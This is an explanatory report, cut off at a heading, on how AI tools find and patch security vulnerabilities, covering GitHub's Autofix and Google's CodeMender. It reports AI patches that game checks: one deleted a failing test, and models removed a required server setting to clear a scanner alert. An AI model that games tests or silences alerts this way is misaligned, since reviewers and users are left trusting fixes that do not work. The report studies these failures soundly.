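# From finding security flaws to repairing them: AI systems that write fixes into production code

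## What it means to find, suggest, write and deploy a security fix

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over private data or run the attacker's own commands. For a long time, finding such flaws and repairing them were mostly separate jobs. A tool searched the program and listed suspected flaws. A programmer then decided which were real and wrote patches, which are code edits meant to repair them. Systems built on large language models now do parts of both jobs. Some show replacement code beside the warning. Others are coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. They can prepare a whole repair and submit it for approval. Most products still require a person to approve the change, though a few older and narrower systems have changed running software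 without that approval.

Much of the pressure to automate repair comes from how easy it has become to find flaws. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a guide from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other widely used open-source projects, divides the work into scanning, triage (deciding which findings are real and urgent), writing and releasing fixes, and getting users to upgrade. AI has sped up scanning so much that projects can't keep up with triage, and Kubernetes is starting to run short of capacity to write fixes too.

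### A function with a flaw in it

The following function, in the programming language C, greets a user by name. The comment at the top states what its author intended.

```c
/* Greets a user. A name may have up to 63 characters.
   A longer name is an error: the function returns -1. */
int greet(const char *name) {
    char buffer[64];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buffer);
    return 0;
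}
```

The line `char buffer[64]` reserves 64 bytes of memory. The library function `strcpy` then copies the name into it byte by byte, up to and including the zero byte that marks the end of every C string. The code doesn't check the name's length first, and `strcpy` doesn't receive the buffer's size, so it can't stop at the end of the buffer. A name of 63 characters fills the buffer exactly, with its zero byte in the last place. A name of 64 characters needs 65 bytes, so `strcpy` writes the extra byte into the adjacent memory.

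MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this mistake, the "classic" buffer overflow. The overflow generally crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully can often make the program run code of their choosing.

### What a scanner can show

Static analysis means examining source code for flaws without running it. In its simplest form, the tool looks for calls to functions known to be risky. LLVM's *clang-analyzer-security.insecureAPI.strcpy* documents one such rule, which warns on uses of `strcpy` and the related `strcat`. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, keeps a copy of the warning message in its source code. The message describes the call as "insecure as it does not provide bounding of the memory buffer" and recommends switching to a function that takes a length. A scanner with this rule would print that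 message for `greet`.

A scanner can produce the warning with almost no work, even for code that no test has ever run. But the warning doesn't show whether a long name can ever reach that line. Lenny Maiorani, who proposed the rule in 2011, wanted a warning any time `strcpy` appeared. In *review request*, Clow (2011) replied by asking whether the tool could first check if the source text is a constant, since a constant's length is known in advance.

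A warning about code that has no flaw is a false alarm. In a typical example from a 2024 mailing-list exchange, a contributor to musl, a C standard library, sent in a patch that replaced a `strcpy` call because a static analysis tool had flagged it as unsafe. Felker (2024), in *lookup_name*, objected that the buffer was large enough for any valid hostname and that the code checked the hostname just before copying it. The tool had matched a pattern correctly, but the code did not need repair.

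More elaborate scanners trace how data moves through a program instead of matching function names. They raise false alarms too, because their designers would rather report a path that no real run can take than miss one that an attacker can use. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms that a scanner at the Chinese company Tencent had raised on its advertising software. Reviewers had found 328 of them to be false, and each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to check, so the false ones alone would have taken about 55 to 110 hours. The study also found that combining language models with static analysis could remove 94 to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones, though it covered only three kinds of bug in one company's code.

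### What a crash can show

Fuzzing is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Barton Miller and others proposed it in 1990, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). To fuzz `greet`, a programmer writes a harness, a small program that passes each generated input to the function, and leaves it running. Eventually the fuzzer produces a name that is far too long. Suppose it is the letter A repeated 100 times and the program crashes. A crash is better evidence than a warning because anyone can run the same input and see the program fail.

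The absence of a crash is much weaker evidence, because a fuzzer finds nothing in code that its harnesses never reach. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) found that fuzzing exercised an average of about 32% of reachable lines for 337 changes in 12 open-source projects. Most of the shortfall came from the harnesses available at the time, and modern ones typically cover nearly all of the same kind of change. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how vulnerabilities can remain in code that fuzzing doesn't reach. An auditor found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework on many Linux desktops, after it had been under continuous fuzzing for seven years in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects. The fuzzing covered around 19% of GStreamer's code.

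A fuzzer can also reach a line without finding the bug in it. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a web-server function 1,910 times without triggering a division by zero that occurs only when one field in the request holds the value 4312.

Some memory errors do not cause a crash even when the fuzzer triggers them. A name of 64 characters makes `greet` write a single byte too far, and if that byte is unused, the program carries on. Programmers therefore fuzz with a sanitizer switched on. A sanitizer is instrumentation that stops a program and reports the error when the program misuses memory or breaks another checked rule. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documents a widely used one, which the compiler builds into the program on request. With it, the 64-character name stops `greet` at the `strcpy` line, and the report lists the chain of function calls that led there. LLVM's developers expect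 almost no false alarms from it, except in checks on some container types. However, it roughly halves the program's speed, and the developers warn against building it into production software, so programmers use it during testing.

MITRE also notes that a sanitizer can catch an error only if someone supplies inputs that reach the faulty code, and that it reports the error condition, which may be some way from the original mistake. In `greet` the missing length check is next to the bad write, but in a large program one function may miscalculate a length and cause another to write past the end of a buffer much later. Meta, whose engineers built AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI repair, found that crash reports often don't list the function that needs fixing.

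### From a crash to a proof of concept

A proof of concept is an input or script that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. The fuzzer's 100 letters crash `greet` when a harness calls it directly, but they aren't yet a proof of concept. If the only way to reach `greet` in the finished product is through a web form that cuts every name to 40 characters, no outsider can cause the overflow, so the bug is not currently a vulnerability. A proof of concept would have to cause the overflow by sending the long name through the form.

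Maintainers, who run a software project and decide which changes go in, now insist on this difference. CNCF tells people who report flaws that a report without a proof of concept will get low priority. It also describes the bad proofs of concept that AI models write. Some are only unit tests, which call one piece of code in isolation. Others copy code out of the project and attack the copy, because this is easier for a model than attacking the real application. CNCF takes this as a hint that the application may be safe.

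Even a good proof of concept shows only one way to trigger a flaw. The 100-letter name proves that `greet` overflows at 100 letters, but it doesn't test names of 64, 101 or 5,000 letters. A repair could therefore pass this test and still let `greet` overflow at other lengths.

### One correct patch and two wrong ones

A correct patch for `greet` adds two lines before the copy:

```c
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buffer))
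        return -1;
```

`strlen` counts the characters in the name without the zero byte, and `sizeof(buffer)` is 64. Names of 64 characters or more now produce the error described in the comment, and a name of 63 characters still fits. The scanner still gives its warning because its rule looks for `strcpy`, which the function still uses. The warning was correct before the patch but is now a false alarm, like the one in musl, so anyone who judged repairs by whether the warning disappeared would reject this patch.

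Now suppose that someone works only from the crashing input:

```c
    if (strlen(name) == 100)
        return -1;
```

The program builds and the proof of concept no longer crashes it, but a name with 101 letters still overflows the buffer. Few programmers would write a fix this crude, but a check on some accidental feature of a crashing file has the same defect and is harder to spot. MITRE advises against relying only on a search for malicious inputs because such a search is likely to miss at least one.

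The other wrong patch errs in the opposite direction:

```c
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buffer) - 1)
        return -1;
```

No name can overflow the buffer now. But a user whose name has exactly 63 characters, which the comment allows, gets an error. This is a regression, something that worked before a change and fails after it.

If the project's tests consist of a few short names and the 100-letter name that caused the crash, all three patches pass. A plausible patch passes the available checks, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour. *ComPass* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, and calls a patch overfitting if it passes the tests but doesn't match the fix the developer intended. Which patches count as plausible depends on the tests. A test with 101 letters would expose the patch that blocks only length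 100, and a test with 63 would expose the one that rejects valid names. The makers of Frama-C, an analysis tool for C, include a test program that copies a hostname into a 64-byte buffer. Its long hostname has exactly 64 characters, which is one byte too many once the zero byte is added.

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study of three early repair tools, none based on language models, in which 92 to 98% of the patches were overfitting, meaning that they passed the tests without correctly fixing the bug. Meta found a similar problem when its engineers tried several language models on 113 of the simpler flaws in AutoPatchBench. Each model produced a patch that built and stopped the crash in about 60% of cases. That share fell to between 5 and 11% after more fuzzing and a comparison of the patched program's behaviour with that of the version a human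 had repaired. Security experts also read 44 patches from one model that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted five. Newer models have long since overtaken those tested, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so the percentages are no guide to current systems, but they do show that building and no longer crashing is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

Writing a fix is difficult partly because code alone does not establish what its author intended. In an example much like `greet`, Meta fixes an overflow by using `strncpy`, a copying function that accepts a length, to shorten long input. That would be wrong in `greet`, because the comment specifies an error and the user would instead get a greeting with a shortened name. In another program, shortening the input might be the right behavior.

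`strncpy` is also risky because, as MITRE warns, it may leave off the final zero byte when the text fills the buffer, and `printf` would then read past the end. Meta's version adds the zero byte explicitly, but the replacement that the contributor proposed for musl did not. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler warns that AI-written fixes may fail in all these ways, by repairing only a special case, introducing a new vulnerability or interfering with correct operation.

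### From the edit to the running system

Writing the two correct lines does not yet protect anyone. A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change. A patch's author normally edits a branch, a separate line of work within the repository, so the main version stays unchanged. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines the change would add and remove. Someone with the right permission can accept or refuse it.

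Opening the pull request usually starts the automated tests. A server builds the program with the change and runs the project's test suite, and often a static analysis scan. Some projects also fuzz the program, either at this stage or daily. *Raise or Check?* (2026) explains that continuous fuzzing also checks that bugs it found earlier have not come back. `greet`, for example, would be rerun on the 100 letters after every later change.

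Next, a maintainer reads the change. CNCF holds that the code's owner is responsible for the repair, and that a developer who submits AI-written code is accountable for it. If satisfied, the maintainer merges the change, which means accepting it into the main version of the code.

Deploying a fix means putting the changed code into the system that users depend on. A company that runs its own web service might install the new version on a few servers, watch the error rate for an hour and then extend it to the rest. Some companies deploy merged code automatically, so approving a pull request in practice also approves its deployment. A fix to an open-source library takes longer to reach users because the maintainers have to publish a release, the makers of each product that contains the library have to adopt it, and the users of those products have to upgrade.

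If something goes wrong after deployment, operators can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. Rolling back the patch with the 63-character mistake would restore service to people with long names, but it would also restore the overflow. Maintainers of a published library cannot roll back other people's systems, so they can only publish another release.

### Five steps of authority

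An automated tool can carry out this process up to any point. The table lists five steps where the tool might stop and what remains to be done after each.

| Step | What the tool does | Check that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Report a flaw | Issues a warning or a crash report | A developer decides whether it is real and writes the repair |
| Suggest a snippet | Shows replacement code to a developer | The developer decides whether to put it into the code |
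| Open a pull request | Edits files on a branch and proposes the change | Automated tests, then a maintainer who accepts or refuses |
| Merge | Changes the main version of the code | The release process: further tests, and whoever starts the deployment |
| Deploy | Changes the system that users depend on | Monitoring and rollback, after users already have the change |

Write authority is permission to change a repository or a running system without another party's approval. A tool has this authority over the main version of the code only from the merge onwards. An agent that finds the overflow in `greet`, writes the two lines, tests them and opens a pull request has done nearly all the work, but it has not changed anything that users run. People may fairly call it autonomous in how it works, but it has not repaired production code on its own. Whether a tool can merge its own fix depends as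 much on the project's settings as on the product. If a project's owners let pull requests merge automatically once the tests pass, the maintainer in the third row of the table is no longer involved.

Four questions are enough to place a system on this scale. The first is what triggers it, which may be a schedule, a new change to the code, a crash report, an attack in progress or a person's command. The second is what it may write to, which ranges from nothing, through a branch and the main version, to the memory of a running program. The third is what checks the result. Rerunning the crashing input is a much weaker check than running a full test suite or having an expert read the fix. The fourth is who can stop it, and whether they can do so before users have the change or only afterwards.

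Suppose a hypothetical tool starts work whenever a fuzzer reports a crash in `greet`. It is allowed to write to a branch, and it tests its patches on the crashing input and a few short names. A maintainer can stop a patch by declining the pull request. The patch that blocks only names of length 100 would pass all the tool's tests and reach the maintainer marked as tested.

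## GitHub's code scanning: from alerts to suggested edits to pull requests

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts the repositories of many software projects. Its code scanning feature at first only reported flaws, which developers then had to fix. In 2024 GitHub added Copilot Autofix, which shows a suggested edit beside the alert. In July 2026 it released a preview of Agentic Autofix, a coding agent that edits the code itself and opens a pull request. In each version the customer decides whether to merge a fix.

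### How CodeQL follows untrusted data

CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, supplies the alerts, though customers can add other scanners. CodeQL stores code in a form that people can search like a database, so a security researcher can write a query that describes a kind of flaw and find every place that matches. By default, scans run periodically on a project's main branch and also on pull requests, according to GitHub's *About code scanning alerts*.

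One query looks for SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In an injection attack, someone types part of a command into a field meant for ordinary text. The Python function below, adapted from an example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, looks up a user by the name in a web address.

```python
def find_user(request, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name
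    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

When a visitor asks for `alice`, the function returns Alice's record. But the input `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row, so the function returns some other user's record.

CodeQL finds the flaw by tracing a path through the program from a source, where outside data enters (here `name`), to a sink, where such data can do harm (here `cursor.execute`). To trace it, CodeQL builds a graph with a node for each value and an edge wherever one value can pass into another. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would stop at the function's second line, where `query` is a new string that contains the name. CodeQL therefore uses taint tracking, which adds edges to values derived from the untrusted one.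 GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`, where `y` is untrusted if `x` is. CodeQL can trace data within one function or across the whole program, but tracing across the whole program takes much more computing time.

Unlike a warning that `strcpy` appears somewhere, a CodeQL alert of this kind includes a route by which outside data could reach the dangerous call. Developers can open the route on GitHub, and GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* suggests they check whether CodeQL missed a point where the program makes the data safe.

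The graph has gaps. CodeQL cannot compute flows through library functions whose source code it lacks, and the targets of some calls are determined only when the program runs. Since April 2026, teams have also been able to name a function in a configuration file and have CodeQL treat its output as safe, as described in GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026). (GitHub calls such a function a sanitizer, which is unrelated to the crash-reporting instrumentation used in fuzzing.) If the function doesn't clean its input, CodeQL still stops following the data there and the alert disappears.

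### What the model receives and what it returns

GitHub released the first version of Autofix to paying customers as a beta in March 2024 (GitHub, *Code scanning now suggests AI-powered autofixes for CodeQL alerts in pull request*, 2024). It made Autofix generally available in August and extended it to open-source projects in September (GitHub, *Now available for free on all public repositories*, 2024).

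For each alert, GitHub's software assembles a prompt. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, a public account of the feature and its limits, lists the contents:

- the alert itself, including the path from source to sink
- short pieces of code around the source, the sink and any other location on the path or in the alert message
- roughly the first ten lines of every file involved, which usually hold its imports
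- the help text for the query that raised the alert

For `find_user`, the model would receive the function, the imports above it and the path from `name` to `cursor.execute`. It would also receive the query's help text, which includes an example fix.

In *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024), GitHub engineer Tiferet Gazit described the format of the model's replies in the first version. The model returns an explanation in plain language, the edits, and a list of any packages the fix needs. It writes each edit as a "before" block and an "after" block, because models asked for a standard patch often got the line numbers wrong. GitHub's software then finds the "before" text in the real file, allowing for small differences, and checks the result for errors in syntax, names and types. It also checks that any new package exists and has no known vulnerabilities. The model may edit only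 code that was in the prompt, which keeps it from inventing the rest of the program.

A good reply for the example would replace the two lines that build and run the query with this one:

```python
        cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [name])
```

The database library now receives the command and the name separately, so it treats the name as data whatever characters it contains.

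The developer can commit the suggestion, edit it first or dismiss it. Committing it triggers the project's usual tests and another scan, as any other change would. For an alert already in the main branch, the developer presses one button to generate a fix and another to open a draft pull request with it. Neither CodeQL nor the project's tests run on that fix before the developer opens the pull request.

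Gazit's version handled only JavaScript and TypeScript. The feature now also covers some of the queries for C#, C and C++, Go, Java and Kotlin, Swift, Python, Ruby and Rust. It used GPT-4o at its 2024 launch. As of July 2026, GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* lists GPT-5.3-Codex as the model.

GitHub acknowledges that suggestions can fail in the ways Wheeler listed for AI-written fixes, and that they may also name a package the model made up. An attacker who guesses which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. In *Code scanning autofix*, GitHub's feedback thread for the beta, one user reported that an accepted fix stopped the program from compiling because a new method could raise an error that the surrounding code did not handle.

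### What the agentic version adds

In December 2025, GitHub's *Code scanning alert assignees are now generally available* (2025) announced that customers could assign an alert to Copilot's coding agent much as they would to a colleague. Agentic Autofix, which entered public preview on 10 July 2026, builds a repair process around that assignment. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes how the agent explores the relevant files, writes a fix and re-runs CodeQL. The agent tries again if the result is unsatisfactory, then opens a draft pull request that summarises the fix and the checks it ran. Writing a fix typically takes two to four minutes.

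Reading other files matters for some repairs. Suppose `find_user` relied on a shared helper function that built queries for the whole website. The earlier model would get only the snippet of the helper that was on the path. The agent can check what else calls the helper before changing it, so it is less likely to break a page outside the alert.

A user with write access to the repository starts the agent by assigning it one or more alerts, and it can fix several in a single pull request. A script can also assign alerts through GitHub's programming interface, so a company could have every new alert start a repair automatically. The agent writes to a branch, and reviewers can reject the pull request or ask the agent for changes by commenting on it. Administrators can switch the feature off. In September 2026 GitHub extended the process to code quality findings, with up to 25 per assignment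 (GitHub, *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*, 2026).

GitHub's descriptions of the agent's checks differ. The July announcement says the agent re-runs the original analysis to confirm that the alert closes. According to the documentation, however, the agent re-runs CodeQL with only the standard set of queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert from a customer's own query or from the extended security set. GitHub also does not guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners. Marcelo Oliveira, GitHub's vice president of product management, went further than the documentation in a November 2026 interview, Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, saying that the agent re-runs both the detection engines and the project's tests. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* promises validation only on a "best-effort basis", though the agent notes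 in the pull request when it could not validate a fix or when the alert may be a false alarm. Reviewers therefore need to read which checks the agent ran on each change.

### When the alert disappears and the flaw stays

Suppose the checks do run and CodeQL no longer raises the alert. The SQL example shows why that may not be enough. GitHub's help page for the query includes a second wrong version, which differs from the correct repair by two quotation marks:

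```python
        cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'", [name])
```

Most database libraries put their own quotation marks around the name. Here those marks cancel out the pair already in the query, so the name ends up outside the quotation and an attacker can add a command without typing a quotation mark. A rule that looks for queries built from user data could well find nothing, because the query text is now constant and the name is passed separately, as in the correct repair. The project's tests might catch the error if they look up an ordinary user, because `alice` would now produce a malformed command.

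An edit can also silence an alert by sending the data through a library call that CodeQL can't follow or a function that the team has wrongly declared safe, or by removing the feature that needed the data.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably a clean scan indicates secure code. They had three language models write Python programs and used static analysis alerts to guide the code under several methods. They judged security without using the analysers. On 73 tasks chosen because they tend to provoke alerts, they made 12 comparisons between guided and unguided code. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share that both worked and were secure did so in only two.

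| Model, with and without alerts added to its prompt | Working and free of alerts | Working and judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, without | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with | 44.3% | 30.6% |

For the Qwen model, the scanner results showed a large improvement, but the security judgement showed none. The gap comes partly from alerts on code that was already secure and partly from fixes that broke the program.

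In another set of tasks, the specification required a web server to accept connections from outside, a setting that one scanner rule flags. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. This cleared the alert but made the server unreachable from outside.

The study doesn't measure Autofix. It used Semgrep and Bandit, which mostly match simpler patterns than CodeQL, and the models were writing new programs instead of repairing old ones. A language model judged the security of the code on the 73 tasks. Two human experts agreed with each other in only 33 of 50 cases, and the model agreed with them in about 85% of those 33. A superficial edit should be less likely to pass CodeQL, because CodeQL traces how data moves through the code. Even so, a clean re-run shows only that CodeQL can no longer trace a path it recognises. Better evidence that `find_user`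 is fixed would be a test that sends it a hostile name and checks that no record comes back.

GitHub's own testing of Copilot Autofix has a similar limit. GitHub applied suggested fixes to more than 2,300 alerts from public repositories and counted a fix as successful if it removed the alert, introduced no new alerts or syntax errors, and left the project's test results unchanged. A fix that meets these conditions is a plausible patch. GitHub also checks some fixes by hand. However, it chose alerts in code that tests already cover, so the results may overstate how well the tool works for customers whose code is less thoroughly tested.

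### GitHub's figures and the independent evidence

In the same interview, Oliveira said that customers fixed their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of human-only baselines. That figure comes from the earlier version, which only suggested fixes, so it doesn't measure the agent's performance. He also said that Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review time in 2025. He didn't explain how either number was calculated. Neither measures whether the fixes were correct, and a team could raise its fix rate by accepting suggestions without reading them.

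The older figures have the same weakness. GitHub's *Found means fixed* reported that during the 2024 beta, developers took a median of 28 minutes to commit a suggested fix, against an hour and a half to resolve an alert by hand. For SQL injection, the times were 18 minutes and 3.7 hours. These figures come from customer records, not a controlled trial, so developers may have accepted suggestions mainly for the easier alerts. Maginative's *GitHub's AI Will Now Scan and Automatically Fix Bugs* included a claim that comes closer to measuring the quality of the fixes, that the tool helps remediate more than two-thirds of supported alerts with little or no editing. But "remediate" here may only mean passing GitHub's own tests.

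The closest independent evidence concerns coding agents in general. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 security-related pull requests that five agents had opened on popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Among resolved pull requests, maintainers merged 49.6% of Copilot's, the lowest share of the five, and 86.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex, the highest. The agents did different kinds of work, though. About half of Copilot's security pull requests were vulnerability fixes, a type that maintainers merged only 54% of the time across all agents. The data also predates Agentic Autofix, which gives the agent a specific alert and a scanner to check its fix against, so Agentic Autofix's acceptance rate could be quite different.

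Acceptance is a poor proxy for correctness. Maintainers may reject a sound fix because it is too long to review, and Siddiq and colleagues found that rejection was associated more with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics. Maintainers may also merge a faulty fix. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents and found that they introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses, including injection, the kind of flaw CodeQL's SQL query is designed to find.

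### Who answers for a bad patch

Help Net Security asked Oliveira who is responsible when an AI-written patch fixes one weakness and introduces another. He answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that customers decide what to merge, as with any code change. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a harmful patch reaches users, because GitHub's agent wrote the patch and a customer's developer approved it. Oliveira did not name any remedy that GitHub would owe in that case. GitHub's documentation requires customers to review every suggestion before accepting it.

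The answer therefore depends on a person reading each change, which is difficult when there are many. The interviewer asked what happens if an agent opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. At the 10 to 20 minutes that Tencent's reviewers spent on each scanner alarm, one person would need roughly 330 to 670 hours to check them, or between eight and 17 working weeks. Volunteer maintainers face the same problem with fewer people. A team under that pressure is likely to approve any change with a clean scan and passing tests, so the results of automated checks would determine what is approved, even though GitHub assigns that decision to the customer.

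Oliveira replied that the agent doesn't have to open all the pull requests at once. Customers set the pace, and GitHub's security campaigns group the fixes. He advised security chiefs to remove duplicate and mistaken alerts, then start with flaws that attackers are exploiting or can reach in the deployed application. He said each fix should come with evidence that it removes the weakness without breaking expected behaviour. The advice to start small is sound, and sorting the alerts first would cut the number of patches considerably. Grouping helps less, because reviewers must still understand all ten changes in a pull request with ten fixes, and one wrong fix is easier to miss among nine good ones.

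He was also wary of judging success by how fast alerts close. He preferred to track whether a codebase has fewer high-risk vulnerabilities over time, and to count verified fixes separately from suppressed alerts. But if a team takes that count from CodeQL and verifies its fixes by re-running it, the version of `find_user` with two extra quotation marks could be recorded as a verified fix.

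## Google's OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender: from crash reports to attached patches

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, starts from a crash that anyone can reproduce, whereas GitHub's agent starts from an alert, which may describe a code path that no real input can take. For most of its history, OSS-Fuzz reported crashes and left the repairs to each project's maintainers. In July 2026, Google began attaching patches to some reports. CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, writes the patches, and maintainers still decide whether to use them.

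### From crash reports to model-written harnesses

When Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, the service automated finding bugs, reporting them and confirming fixes, but maintainers still had to write the fixes. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes a bug in FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices. A few hours after a change to FreeType's code, OSS-Fuzz found an input that made the library read past the end of a block of memory. It notified the maintainer, who fixed the bug, and then it confirmed the fix, all within a day. Projects that join accept a 90-day deadline for disclosing new bugs, so if a repair takes too long, attackers can read about the flaw while users are still exposed to it.

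The service also depended on maintainers to write the harnesses for their projects. In 2023 OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of the average project's code, according to Google (2023), so its engineers tried having a language model write more harnesses. Their software picked a poorly covered part of a project, put that code into a prompt, ran the model's harness and measured the change in coverage. If the harness didn't compile, the software prompted the model to correct the errors. Coverage of tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, rose from 38% to 69%, while the smallest gain among the sample projects was 1.5%.

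By November 2024, harnesses that AI had written or improved had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and Google (2024) estimated it had been there for two decades. Google reported it on 16 September, and a fix came out on 16 October. By then, models could draft a harness, get it to compile, correct its mistakes and sort the crashes it produced. Google named fixing the vulnerabilities as the next step.

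### An early experiment with patches

Google had already tried automated repair on its own code. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) reported that a pipeline built around the company's Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs it tried to fix. The bugs came from Google's internal C and C++, Java and Go projects, not from OSS-Fuzz, and sanitizers had caught them during unit tests. Meta describes the dataset as proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

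The pipeline first had to choose which file to edit, because the code that triggers a sanitizer is often not the code at fault. The engineers asked the language model to choose, but it did worse than they had hoped. They then trained a small separate model on thousands of past bugs to score how likely each file was to need the change. The language model received the whole file and did better when the prompt marked exactly where the error had occurred. The pipeline tested each proposed fix and tried several models in turn, giving each a few attempts.

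Engineers then read the fixes that had passed every test and rejected 10 to 20% of them. Some didn't fix the problem, and others made the code worse. One proposed patch deleted the failing test instead of fixing the code. Another dealt with a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination, by making the program do everything in sequence.

The engineers sent the remaining fixes to the owners of the code, who accepted about 95% without discussion, a higher rate than for changes written by people. Nowakowski and Keller suggest that the earlier filtering may explain the higher rate, but they also warn that reviewers may have trusted the fixes more because a machine had produced them.

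Agents soon scored much higher on OSS-Fuzz's own bugs, though by a weaker standard. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* tested AutoCodeRover, a different agent from CodeMender, on past vulnerabilities from the service. The agent produced plausible patches for 61 to 72% of them, while Google's 15% counted fixes in a process that ended with human review. The two results also came from different bugs, so they can't show how much the technology improved.

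### How CodeMender looks for the cause

Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, after six months of work. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The agent has a debugger, which lets it pause a program and inspect its memory, and a tool for searching source code. These let it look beyond the file where the crash occurred, which the 2024 pipeline could do only by guessing at another file.

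In one repair that Popa and Flynn describe, the crash report showed a buffer overflow in the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. The faulty code was elsewhere, in how the program tracked XML elements. XML marks up text with nested tags, and a program that reads it usually keeps a list of open elements, called a stack, adding an element when a tag opens and removing the latest one when a tag closes. CodeMender used the debugger's output and a code search to find the mistake in the stack handling, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

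The following simplified code has the same kind of flaw but is not from that project. An earlier part of the program has measured the document's maximum nesting depth and reserved exactly that many places in `p->open`.

```c
void start_element(struct parser *p, const char *name) {
    p->open[p->depth] = name;    /* the crash happens here */
    p->depth++;
}

void end_element(struct parser *p) {
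    p->depth--;
}

/* For tags such as <br/>, which open and close at once. */
void empty_element(struct parser *p, const char *name) {
    start_element(p, name);
}
```

The document `<p><br/><br/></p>` is never more than two elements deep, so the list has two places. The program puts `p` in one and the first `br` in the other. `empty_element` should then remove the `br`, but it doesn't. The program therefore writes the second `br` past the end of the list, and a sanitizer reports the overflow in `start_element`, where nothing is wrong. The correct patch adds one line, `end_element(p);`, at the end of `empty_element`.

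Someone who looked only at the crash might instead add one place to the list. The original document would then fit, but a third `<br/>` would overflow the list again. Another patch could make `start_element` return an error when the list is full, which would stop every overflow but reject valid documents.

### How it checks a patch

When OSS-Fuzz supplies a crash, CodeMender receives the crash details and the surrounding source code. It explores several possible causes in parallel before choosing a patch, and revises the patch if a check fails. Popa and Flynn list its tools for analysing code and checking patches. They report that it used the debugger and code search on the XML bug, but not whether it used any others or how much each tool contributes. The table shows what each tool could reveal about the simplified version.

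| Tool | What it does | What it could reveal here |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | `empty_element` adds to the list and never removes anything |
| Dynamic analysis | Observes the program while it runs | `depth` is 2 before the second `<br/>`, when it should be 1 |
| Fuzzing | Runs the program on generated inputs | A document with three `<br/>` tags overflows the enlarged list |
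| Differential testing | Gives two versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results | The patch that returns an error rejects documents that the old version accepted |
| SMT solver | Works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once | Whether any document could make `depth` exceed the size of the list |
| Critic model | A language model that compares the original code with the changed code and looks for regressions | The new error affects valid documents |

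Differential testing can catch the last of these mistakes because an overflow does not always cause a visible failure. In an ordinary build without a sanitizer, the second `br` may land in unused memory, so users may have been opening such documents for years without trouble. But a security patch has to change what the program does with some inputs, and comparing the patched program with the old version doesn't by itself show which differences the developer wanted.

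An SMT solver can give the strongest result in the table because it can rule out every input at once instead of trying them one by one. That result holds only for the part of the program that someone has translated into conditions, and large programs with many loops are hard to translate in full. The critic can read any code, but it gives a language model's judgement without proof, and it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the patch.

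In Popa and Flynn's other example, CodeMender repaired a problem with an object's lifetime, the period during which a program may safely use a piece of memory. The project generated some of its C code with its own system, and CodeMender had to modify that system because regenerating the code would have erased any fix made directly in it.

### Rewriting code before anyone finds a bug

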